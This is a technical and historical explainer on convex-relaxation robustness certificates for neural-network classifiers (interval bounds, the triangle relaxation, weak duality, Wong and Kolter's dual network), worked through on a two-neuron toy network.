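# Convex-relaxation robustness certificates from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind

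## What a robustness certificate is and how a convex relaxation gives one

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to one particular input, within a stated set of changes, can alter one trained neural network's answer. For an image classifier, the set typically contains every change that shifts each pixel by at most some small amount. These changes produce far too many pictures to test one by one, so only a proof can cover them all.

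Starting in 2017, machine-learning groups at Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford and the London company DeepMind computed such certificates by convex relaxation. They replaced the exact question about the network, which is intractable in general, with an easier one that never leads to certifying a network that isn't robust. Their proofs were fast but could fail for a robust network, and several of the groups trained networks so that the proofs would succeed. In the same years, other researchers at Stanford built Reluplex, a solver that always decides the exact question given enough time. The difference may reflect professional background, since people from optimization and machine learning would look for a bound they could compute quickly and improve by training, while people from formal verification would look for a definite yes or no. Whether this explanation is right depends on how the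 methods work, and they share a few ideas.

### Networks and the changes an attacker may make

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, and the layer turns a vector x into f(Ax + b). Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) for f. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Below, ẑ is the input to a ReLU and z is its output. A classifier has one output per class and assigns the input to the class with the largest output.

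Even small networks can be opaque. Bollig gives one with three ReLUs that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which is the larger of x1 and x2. When he keeps the same arrangement but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, it is no longer clear what function the network computes.

Adversarial examples made this opacity a practical worry. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe them as inputs that people cannot tell from normal ones but that are tuned to make the network err. Proving that none exist requires first specifying what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, do this by giving each input a set of allowed perturbations, meant to capture which images look alike. The usual choice lets each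 coordinate change by at most epsilon. The resulting inputs form a cube centred on the original, called the epsilon ball in the ℓ∞ norm.

The cube is a crude model of visual similarity. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same but may lie far outside the cube, where the certificate does not apply. Mądry and colleagues themselves call for more comprehensive notions of similarity. The cube's appeal is partly mathematical. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the ℓ∞ norm is common because it leads to linear constraints.

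### A toy network

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the methods comparable. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to take any value in [−1, 1], which is an epsilon ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). It has two hidden neurons,

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and the task is to find the largest possible value of z1 + z2.

Each neuron is either on or off, so there are four cases. With both on, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. With only z1 on, it is x1 + x2, and with only z2 on, it is x1 − x2, both of which are at most 2. With both off, it is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the network attains it at every point on the line segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1).

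### Attacks, and training against them

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search starts somewhere in the allowed set and computes the gradient of the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the input. It takes a small step that increases the loss, and if the step has left the allowed set it returns to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

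x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sgn(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, α for the step size and Π for the return to the allowed set. For the cube, Π simply clips each coordinate.

They also use the search as a defence. Adversarial training chooses weights that minimize the average *worst-case* loss rather than the ordinary average loss, so it is a minimization with a maximization inside it. PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, and the training step then uses the perturbed input in place of the original. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their best network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding accuracy was 46%.

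These percentages are the results of particular attacks. To check whether PGD was missing points with higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches will rarely do much better. Mądry and colleagues claim little more than that, and they concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

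The toy network shows how a gradient search can miss the maximum. Suppose PGD maximizes z1 + z2 instead of a loss. In the quarter of the square where x1 lies below −|x2|, both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so a search that starts there never moves and returns 0. From almost any start elsewhere, it climbs to 2. Random restarts solve this problem in two dimensions, but there is no guarantee that they solve it in the thousands of dimensions of an image.

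Wong and Kolter note that Athalye and colleagues had broken many of the defences submitted to a recent machine-learning conference before its review period ended. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) argue that tests against weak attackers can lead to false conclusions about robustness, and that we need guarantees against any attacker.

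### Verification as a search for the largest violation

Dvijotham and colleagues turn the guarantee into an optimization problem. A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. They write the condition as a linear inequality, c·y + d ≤ 0, where y is the vector of outputs. To express robustness for a correct class i and a wrong class j, they set d to 0 and give c a 1 in position j, a −1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Then c·y is the output for class j minus the output for class i, so the inequality holds exactly when the wrong class's output is no higher than the correct class's. With ten classes, there are nine such inequalities to check.

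Let p* be the maximum of c·y + d over all allowed inputs, which is the largest violation of the specification. If p* is below zero, the specification holds. For the toy network and the specification "z1 + z2 never exceeds 3", the quantity to maximize is z1 + z2 − 3, and p* is −1.

An attack evaluates this quantity at an actual input, so the value it finds is a lower bound on the largest violation, p*. A relaxation maximizes over a larger set that contains every possible combination of inputs and neuron values, along with some impossible ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on p*. An upper bound below zero proves the specification, and an attack that reaches a value above zero refutes it. If neither happens, the specification remains undecided. Over a test set, the error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the certified error is an upper bound. The certified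 error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or for which the method finds no certificate.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where one exists. Verifiers that use relaxations are sound but incomplete. Wong and Kolter note that a detector built on their bound misses no adversarial example within the epsilon ball but also raises false alarms. They add that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a provably stable prediction can still be wrong. Certified error therefore also counts misclassified inputs. The definitions assume exact arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues' survey does not cover rounding errors on real computers.

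### Why exact answers are expensive

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But n ReLUs can have as many as 2^n on/off combinations, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be negative or positive over the allowed set, add combinations, but a large network may have thousands of them.

Katz and colleagues argued that no method avoids this in general, because verification is NP-complete. They encoded 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, in a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three statements is true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of the three statements is true and 0 otherwise.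 The sum of these values over all n clauses can equal n exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast way to decide whether the network can output n would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

The conclusion was right, but the proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the proof must force them towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), for a small δ, to lie between 0 and δ. But the expression equals 0 at x = 1/2, so the requirement also allows intermediate values. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this step and another in the proof, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

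A shorter argument uses neurons much like those of the toy network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, starts with any graph and gives each vertex i an input x_i between 0 and 1. Each edge between i and j contributes ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i), which equals |x_i − x_j|, to a total. The total is convex in each input, so moving an input to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers it. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1. These values split the vertices into two groups, and the total is the number of edges between the groups. Finding the largest such number is MAX-CUT, another classic NP-hard problem. Soltanalian's main theorem is that the problem remains hard when small random noise is added to the weights, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

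These results concern the search for a violation. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the complementary task, showing that no violation exists, is coNP-complete even for very narrow ReLU networks.

The worst-case hardness of exact verification is only a limited argument for relaxations. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Katz and colleagues built an exact solver despite knowing the worst case, reasoning that such solvers often perform reasonably in practice. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time relaxation can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. The case for a relaxation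 therefore depends on how tight it is for the networks people actually use, or on whether networks can be trained to make it tight.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest upper bound comes from tracking, for each neuron, a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose that every input x_i of an affine neuron w·x + b lies between l_i and u_i. The highest value of the neuron takes u_i wherever the weight w_i is positive and l_i wherever it is negative; the lowest value takes the opposite ends. For an epsilon ball around x0 the two results are

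w·x0 + b ± ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + …).

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The procedure then repeats for the next layer.

In the toy network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie in [−2, 2]. Both z1 and z2 therefore lie in [0, 2], and interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4, twice the true maximum. This bound is too loose to prove the specification "z1 + z2 never exceeds 3", even though it is true. Each neuron's range is exact, since z1 reaches 2 at (1, 1) and z2 reaches 2 at (1, −1), but no single input achieves both because x2 would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic discards the link between neurons that share an input, and the resulting looseness can compound from layer to layer in a deep network. DeepMind later showed that training on interval bounds can make up for much of their looseness.

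### The triangle relaxation

A tighter bound keeps some of the relation between what enters a ReLU and what leaves it. On a graph with ẑ on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical one, the ReLU is a bent line, flat to the left of 0 and rising to the right. A bent line is not a convex set, since the straight segment between two of its points can leave it. If ẑ is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the smallest convex region that contains the bent line is the triangle given by

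z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l).

The first two inequalities keep z on or above the graph of the ReLU. The third keeps z on or below the straight line joining the ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u).

A stable neuron needs no relaxation because its ReLU is already linear over the range of its inputs: z = ẑ if l is at least 0, and z = 0 if u is at most 0. All the imprecision comes from the unstable neurons, and its size depends on l and u. At ẑ = 0 the ReLU returns 0, while the triangle extends up to −ul/(u − l). This height is 1 for the toy neurons, where l = −2 and u = 2, and would be 2 with the looser bounds −4 and 4. Good bounds on the early neurons therefore have the further benefit of shrinking the triangles.

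Ehlers (2017) used the triangle before Carnegie Mellon did, in the exact solver he described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. His program searches combinations of on and off neurons using a satisfiability solver, a program for logical formulas like those of 3-SAT. Before it branches, it checks the relaxed network under the choices made so far. If the relaxed network has no solution, the program discards every combination that extends those choices. Ehlers took his initial l and u from interval arithmetic, then tightened them by minimizing and maximizing each neuron's value over the relaxed network, a step he could repeat with the improved bounds. Wong and Kolter credit him with the relaxation and note that he used it to prune an exact search, while they used its bound as the certificate. Researchers on both sides of the supposed divide thus used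 the same three inequalities, so the choice of relaxation by itself is weak evidence of a researcher's background.

### Linear programs, semidefinite programs and weak duality

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the verification problem into a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Any linear program can be solved in polynomial time. A semidefinite program is a more general convex problem. Its unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, and its objective and other constraints are linear in these entries. In verification the entries can stand for products of neuron values, such as z1·z2, so a semidefinite program can constrain several neurons jointly, while the triangle treats each neuron separately. The semidefinite program is also larger, because the number of entries grows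 with the square of the number of neurons.

Even a linear program is slow to solve if it has one variable for every neuron of a large network and one must solve it afresh for every image and every wrong class. The groups avoided much of this cost through weak duality. Suppose one wants to maximize f(v) over a simple set V, subject to awkward equations g(v) = 0. Pick any vector of multipliers λ, and add λ·g(v) to the objective. Wherever the equations hold, the addition is zero and changes nothing. Then drop the equations:

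max{ f(v) : v ∈ V, g(v) = 0 } ≤ max{ f(v) + λ·g(v) : v ∈ V }.

The right-hand side ranges over all the points on the left and more, so it cannot be smaller. The multiplier λ weights violations of the equations, and every λ gives a valid upper bound, though some bounds are much tighter than others.

Dvijotham and colleagues apply this with v as the values of all the neurons, equations that tie each layer to the one before, and V as the allowed inputs together with a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Without the equations, the problem splits into small separate problems. For instance, a linear function over a box is largest when each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every other coordinate is at its lower bound. One can then adjust λ to lower the bound and stop at any time, because stopping early leaves a certificate that is looser but still valid. Wong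 and Kolter skip this optimization by setting the multipliers with a formula, and they obtain the bound from a single backward pass through a modified copy of the network. This bound is quick enough to compute that it can be used during training, where gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve it.

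## How several certified defenses appeared within months of each other in 2017 and 2018

Between May 2017 and July 2018, seven teams released methods for certifying neural networks without an exact solver. Hein and Andriushchenko of Saarland University were first, with *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, which they posted in May 2017 and published at the NIPS conference later that year. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi of Stanford followed in October with *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. In November, Wong and Kolter posted the first version of their Carnegie Mellon paper.

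A second Stanford team, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, posted *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* on the preprint server arXiv in January 2018. The paper presented a semidefinite certificate for networks with one hidden layer. DeepMind's paper, by Dvijotham and colleagues, came in March. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues, presented fast linear bounds in April. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev of ETH Zurich published *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* at the ICML conference that July.

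Publication dates make the papers look closer together in time than they were. Both Stanford papers appeared at ICLR 2018, and the Carnegie Mellon, ETH and Weng papers all appeared at ICML 2018, although the first versions of the Carnegie Mellon and Weng papers were five months apart.

### Who was first

The Carnegie Mellon paper appeared on arXiv two months before the second Stanford team's. But Raghunathan and colleagues write that Kolter and Wong's work "appeared shortly after an initial version of our paper". That initial version must therefore date from November 2017 at the latest, and it was probably the submission to ICLR, which makes papers public during review.

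Wong and Kolter call the Stanford work concurrent and by far the most similar to their own. Raghunathan and colleagues call the Carnegie Mellon work "parallel and independent" and credit both works with the first certifiable, trainable and scalable defence for two-layer networks. Wong and Kolter also trained a network with their method for the Stanford team's comparison.

Hein and Andriushchenko's claim to give the first formal robustness guarantees for individual inputs is harder to accept, because the exact solver Reluplex had been on arXiv since February 2017. Raghunathan and colleagues also credit Bastani and colleagues with tractable certificates in 2016, though these work only when epsilon is so small that no neuron switches on or off anywhere in the allowed set.

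### Defences that kept failing

Most of these papers begin by noting that defences tested against existing attacks were repeatedly defeated by stronger ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, lasted until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016. Adversarial training against a single gradient step also failed against stronger attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

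The most systematic demonstration was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, February 2018). It examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed, without proof, robustness to an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means the defence denied the attacker a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Some of the seven contained steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

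To see the problem, suppose a defender rounds x1 and x2 to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before passing them to the toy network. A tiny change in the input almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it starts. Athalye and colleagues get around this by keeping the rounding when they compute the output but ignoring it when they compute the gradient. The rounded input is close to the original, so this gradient is usually good enough, and the search again climbs to 2 from most starting points. Against random defences, they average the gradient over the randomness.

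Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Six of them kept an accuracy of 9% or less when tested without any adversarial training their inventors had added. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which does not obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its inventors' figure. Athalye and colleagues left out the two Stanford papers because those made provable claims.

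### Hein and Andriushchenko: how fast can the margin shrink?

Hein and Andriushchenko start from the margin, the amount by which the predicted class c outscores another class j. A change to the input can flip the prediction only if it reduces this margin to zero. The margin shrinks by at most the size of the change times the margin's steepest slope between the original and changed inputs. If the margin is 3 and the slope never exceeds 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can flip the prediction.

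The slope is the norm of the difference between the two outputs' gradients. For changes measured in the ℓp norm, the right norm for the gradient is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The slope need only be bounded near the input, say within a ball B(x, R) of radius R, provided that the certificate claims nothing beyond R. The certified radius is therefore

min{ R, (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / max ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q },

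where the maximum runs over all y in B(x, R), and one takes the smallest result over the wrong classes j. A larger R permits a larger certificate but may also bring in steeper slopes, so a binary search picks the best R. Staying local matters because a good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep at the boundaries, and a bound for all inputs would reflect only the steep parts. In their experiments, local bounds gave certified radii up to eight times larger than global ones.

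The maximum is still hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko bound it for networks with one hidden layer, using a smooth substitute for the ReLU whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the image moves by at most R in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the input to a hidden neuron with weight vector u moves by at most R‖u‖₂. This gives a lowest and a highest slope for each neuron, which they combine into a bound for the whole network. With more layers, the method would have to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation grows rapidly. They also trained 32-layer residual networks with a penalty on the gradient differences at the training images, and their attacks then needed changes two to three times larger than against networks with standard regularization. But they had no certificate for these networks, and they name tight bounds for deep networks as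 a major open problem.

Their theorem covers the ℓ∞ norm, but they worked out the bound only for ℓ2. The theorem assumes a smooth function, though Weng and colleagues note that earlier work extended it to ReLUs. One can convert an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ by fitting the cube inside a Euclidean ball, but this can loosen the bound. In the toy network, z1 + z2 is 0 at the centre and its steepest Euclidean slope is 2. The square reaches a distance of √2 from its centre, so the bound is 2√2, or about 2.83, which lies between the true maximum of 2 and the interval bound of 4. The bound is exact for the disc, so all of the looseness comes from covering a square with a disc.

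That looseness grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the smallest ball that contains a cube with epsilon 0.1 has radius 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Hein and Andriushchenko show a handwritten 1 that their most robust type of neural network classifies as an 8 after a Euclidean change of 2.6, so no valid ℓ2 certificate for that network and image can reach 2.8.

### Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi: a guarantee about averages

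Sinha and colleagues instead certify an upper bound on the average loss when an attacker shifts the whole distribution of data. The function c(z, z0), normally the squared Euclidean distance, measures how far an example moves from z0 to z. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average of c over all ways of turning one into the other. The attacker can shift the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, so it may move every image slightly or a few images a long way.

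The bound is a case of weak duality, with a multiplier γ as the price of moving. Define

φ(z0) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0) },

the highest loss the attacker can reach from z0 after paying that price. The average loss after any attack equals the average of loss minus γ times cost, plus γ times the average cost. The first part is at most the average of φ and the second is at most γρ, so the attacked loss never exceeds γρ plus the average of φ.

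This is a certificate only if the search finds the true maximum in φ, because stopping at a lower peak gives too small a number. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a smooth loss. If the loss's gradient changes at a rate of at most L and γ is at least L, the penalty cancels any upward curvature, so the function is concave and gradient ascent finds its maximum. ReLU networks fail this condition because their gradients jump, so the certified networks use the ELU, a smooth activation.

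Unlike Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, this one works for networks with several layers, but a large γ corresponds to a small attack. In their main MNIST experiment, the function was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow larger attacks, the condition failed for more than 10%, and they concede that their method is then a heuristic like the others. The paper appears to have had a less modest title earlier, since the reference list of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) lists it as "Certifiable distributional robustness with principled adversarial training".

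The concavity argument fails for the ℓ∞ norm. If the penalty grows with the square of the largest change to any pixel, smaller changes to the other pixels do not increase it. The penalty then adds no curvature in those directions, so Sinha and colleagues fall back on a heuristic search. The Euclidean version can bound the average worst-case loss over a set of test images, but it does not identify which images are safe, and using it to cover an ℓ∞ cube introduces the same factor of 28 on MNIST. Their theory also covers data the network has never seen, which Wong and Kolter acknowledge their own method does not. That guarantee needs an extra term for the complexity of the network, which Sinha and colleagues omit from their plots and admit may be too large for security-critical use.

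### Linear bounds and abstract interpretation

Weng and colleagues, from MIT and three other American universities, gave certificates for deep ReLU networks, in ℓ∞ as well as other norms. Their Fast-Lin algorithm encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · ẑ ≤ ReLU(ẑ) ≤ u/(u − l) · (ẑ − l).

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. Because the lines have the same slope, each layer's output stays between two explicit linear functions of the input, and we can compute their extremes over the cube without solving a linear program. In the toy network l = −2 and u = 2, so z1 is at most (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and z2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. When we add these bounds, x2 cancels and leaves x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This is just enough to prove that z1 + z2 never exceeds 3, which interval arithmetic could not prove.

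On small networks, Fast-Lin and a companion algorithm, Fast-Lip, certified radii two to three times smaller than the exact ones from Reluplex, but ran more than 10,000 times faster. They also handled networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. Fast-Lip extends Hein and Andriushchenko's idea of bounding local slopes to deep ReLU networks. Both algorithms only assess networks after training.

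The ETH method came from program analysis. Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on one input at a time. One such description is the box, which amounts to interval arithmetic. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, illustrates it on a small network. Mirman and colleagues made the calculation differentiable so gradient descent could adjust the weights to improve the guaranteed result. A 2019 sequel, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, extended this training to the 34-layer ResNet-34. It reported that the earliest attempts at provable training, including those from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had managed at most two convolutional layers.

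### What explains the timing

The researchers most often say they developed certificates because earlier defences had been broken, and the dates partly support this. Athalye and colleagues posted their results on the ICLR defences in February 2018, after both Stanford papers and the first Carnegie Mellon version. Those results therefore cannot have prompted the earliest certificates, and Wong and Kolter must have added their remark about them later. But Raghunathan and colleagues cite the failures of distillation and single-step adversarial training, and Hein and Andriushchenko had already complained in May 2017 that no countermeasure came with a guarantee. Dvijotham and colleagues cite the ICLR results, but their paper appeared only a month after them, so the work was probably already well under way.

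The failure of earlier defences also led researchers to exact methods. In 2017 Carlini, who had broken several of those defences, worked with three of Reluplex's creators to find the exact smallest adversarial changes for ten inputs to a network of 72 nodes. The broken defences explain why researchers wanted proofs, but not why so many chose methods that can fail to find a proof even when one exists.

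Automatic differentiation software computes the gradients needed for training, which made it easier to train networks against a bound. Hein and Andriushchenko used TensorFlow for their deep networks, and training took ten times as long as usual. Raghunathan and colleagues also used TensorFlow but had to write their own operation to compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. None of the papers credits such software with prompting the work. DeepMind left training for later even though its bound was differentiable.

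The teams mostly borrowed their relaxations. Raghunathan and colleagues adapted Goemans and Williamson's 1995 relaxation of MAX-CUT, Wong and Kolter combined Ehlers's triangle with robust optimization, and Sinha and colleagues used a duality theorem from 2016. Tools as old as the MAX-CUT relaxation don't explain why the papers came out in 2017, but the borrowing suggests that each team used the mathematics it knew. The ETH team did too, drawing on program verification. It also produced a fast, incomplete certificate and trained networks to satisfy it, so a team did not need a background in optimization to choose that approach.

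## Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound and the training built on it

Wong and Kolter compute a weaker bound in one backward pass through the network instead of solving the triangle relaxation's linear program. They train the network until this bound certifies most inputs.

### The margin as a linear program

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the method. If x is the original input and δ the attacker's change, the hidden neurons receive ẑ = W1(x + δ) + b1 and return z = ReLU(ẑ), and the outputs are W2·z + b2. To compare the correct class with one wrong class, let the vector c have 1 for the correct class, −1 for the wrong class and 0 elsewhere. DeepMind uses the opposite signs. Then c·(W2·z + b2) is the margin, and a certificate needs a positive lower bound on it.

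With a triangle in place of each unstable ReLU, the smallest possible margin is the solution of a linear program:

minimize c·(W2·z + b2)

subject to ẑ = W1(x + δ) + b1, with every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε,

and, for each unstable neuron j, z_j ≥ 0, z_j ≥ ẑ_j and (u_j − l_j)z_j ≤ u_j(ẑ_j − l_j).

A stable neuron keeps its exact rule, z_j = ẑ_j or z_j = 0. Wong and Kolter call the set of outputs that the attacker can reach the adversarial polytope. This set is usually not convex, and the triangles enlarge it to a convex set, the "convex outer adversarial polytope" of their title.

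Locus Lab (2019), Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon, solves this program for a small example in a tutorial on the method. The data are 12 points in the plane, each in one of two classes, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.08. An ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons classifies all 12 correctly, and the linear program certifies eight of them. For three of the other four, the square of allowed inputs crosses the boundary between the classes, so no certificate exists. A plot of the boundary shows that the fourth square lies entirely on the correct side, but the relaxation is too loose to prove it.

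Training a network on this program would mean solving it again for every example each time the weights changed.

### A backward pass that bounds the program

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible points each bound the optimal value of the first. Wong and Kolter derive the dual in general, but a shorter argument gives the same result for one hidden layer. It works backward from the output to the input, replacing each neuron with a straight line.

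First let ν̂ = −W2ᵀc, where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix. The margin is then c·b2 − ν̂·z. If ν̂_j is positive, the margin shrinks as z_j grows, so the attacker wants z_j as high as the triangle permits. The top edge of the triangle sets that limit, which gives

−ν̂_j·z_j ≥ −ν_j·ẑ_j + l_j·ν_j, where ν_j = u_j/(u_j − l_j) · ν̂_j.

If ν̂_j is negative, the attacker wants z_j as low as possible. Because z_j is at least 0 and at least ẑ_j, it is also at least α_j·ẑ_j for any α_j between 0 and 1. In this case

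−ν̂_j·z_j ≥ −ν_j·ẑ_j, where ν_j = α_j·ν̂_j.

For a stable neuron, ν_j equals ν̂_j if the neuron is always on and 0 if it is always off.

The expression now depends on ẑ, which is a linear function of the input. Let ν_in = W1ᵀν. The worst δ moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction and costs ε times the sum of the absolute values of ν_in, written ‖ν_in‖₁. Collecting the terms gives the bound:

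J = c·b2 − ν·b1 − ν_in·x − ε‖ν_in‖₁ + Σ l_j·max(ν_j, 0),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons. The true margin can never fall below J, so a positive J rules out the wrong class. If J is positive for every wrong class, the input has a certificate. The last term is never positive, because l_j is negative for an unstable neuron, and each unstable neuron with a positive multiplier makes the bound worse. A deeper network repeats the same two steps, multiplying by a transposed weight matrix and adjusting for the ReLUs, and J gains similar terms for each extra layer.

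This calculation closely resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients in training. Both send a vector backwards through the transposed weight matrices. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies the vector's entry by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off, and Wong and Kolter's dual network does the same for stable neurons. For an unstable neuron, the dual network multiplies a positive entry by u/(u − l), the fraction of the neuron's range above zero, and a negative entry by α. Locus Lab describes the backward pass as a neural network and J as a loss function applied to its result, so standard deep-learning software can evaluate and differentiate the bound.

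The derivation fits the idea that people trained in optimization would look for such a bound, since most convex optimization courses, as Locus Lab remarks, teach the standard form of a linear program's dual. Weng and colleagues derived their bound, Fast-Lin, without duality, by carrying linear functions forward through the network. Locus Lab describes Fast-Lin and several other methods as virtually identical to its own, so the Carnegie Mellon work differed from Fast-Lin mainly in its training.

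### The choice of α

The α_j are the only free variables left in the dual. Any values between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, and the best values give exactly the optimum of the linear program. Wong and Kolter set each α_j to u_j/(u_j − l_j), the factor that already applies to positive entries, rather than searching for the best values.

With this choice, ν_j no longer depends on the sign of ν̂_j. Each ReLU layer then multiplies its vector by a fixed set of numbers, so the dual network is linear and can process many vectors c at once. Geometrically, the choice replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with a single line through the origin, parallel to the top edge. Fast-Lin uses the same two parallel lines. Wong and Kolter also motivate the choice in an appendix by deriving the dual again with conjugate functions.

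The toy network shows both what the bound achieves and what the fixed α costs. The network comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, who use it to compare relaxations. To bound z1 + z2 from above, we can bound −(z1 + z2) from below, so ν̂ is (1, 1). Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the factor u/(u − l) is 1/2 and ν is (1/2, 1/2). The first input receives 1/2 + 1/2 and the second receives 1/2 − 1/2, which makes ν_in equal to (1, 0). All biases are zero and so is the centre of the square, so only two terms of J remain:

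J = −1·(1 + 0) + (−2)·(1/2) + (−2)·(1/2) = −3.

So z1 + z2 is at most 3, the same bound that Fast-Lin gave. No entry of ν̂ is negative here, so α does not affect the bound, and 3 is also the exact optimum of the linear program. The relaxed problem reaches this optimum at the input (1, 0), where it allows both neurons to output 1.5, although each outputs 1 in the actual network.

The choice of α does affect the lower bound on z1 + z2. The true minimum is 0, since a ReLU never returns a negative number. Now ν̂ is (−1, −1), and the fixed choice α = 1/2 gives ν = (−1/2, −1/2), ν_in = (−1, 0) and a lower bound of −1. Setting α = 0 for both neurons gives the exact bound, 0. Interval arithmetic also gives 0, so the fixed choice can produce a looser bound than the method that needs the least computation. Later verifiers recover this precision by optimizing α.

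### Ranges for the hidden neurons

In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds l and u that the triangles require, but in later layers its bounds would be loose.

Wong and Kolter instead treat each neuron in a later layer as the output of a shorter network that ends there. If c is 1 for this neuron and 0 for the others in its layer, J is a lower bound on the neuron's input, and negating c gives an upper bound. They bound the second hidden layer this way, use the bounds to draw its triangles, then repeat the process for each later layer until they reach the output.

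Applied directly, this procedure would require two backward passes for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter's algorithm avoids them because the fixed α makes the dual network linear. The algorithm keeps a product of matrices and extends it one layer at a time, which bounds all the neurons in a layer together.

The computational burden then comes from the two nonlinear terms of J. For the bias and x terms, the algorithm can keep running totals. But computing ε‖ν_in‖₁ requires the absolute value of every entry of ν_in, and computing the last term requires the positive part of every unstable neuron's multiplier. For each neuron in the current layer, the algorithm therefore has to store one number per input coordinate and one per unstable neuron in earlier layers. The computational burden grows with both the size of the input and the number of unstable neurons.

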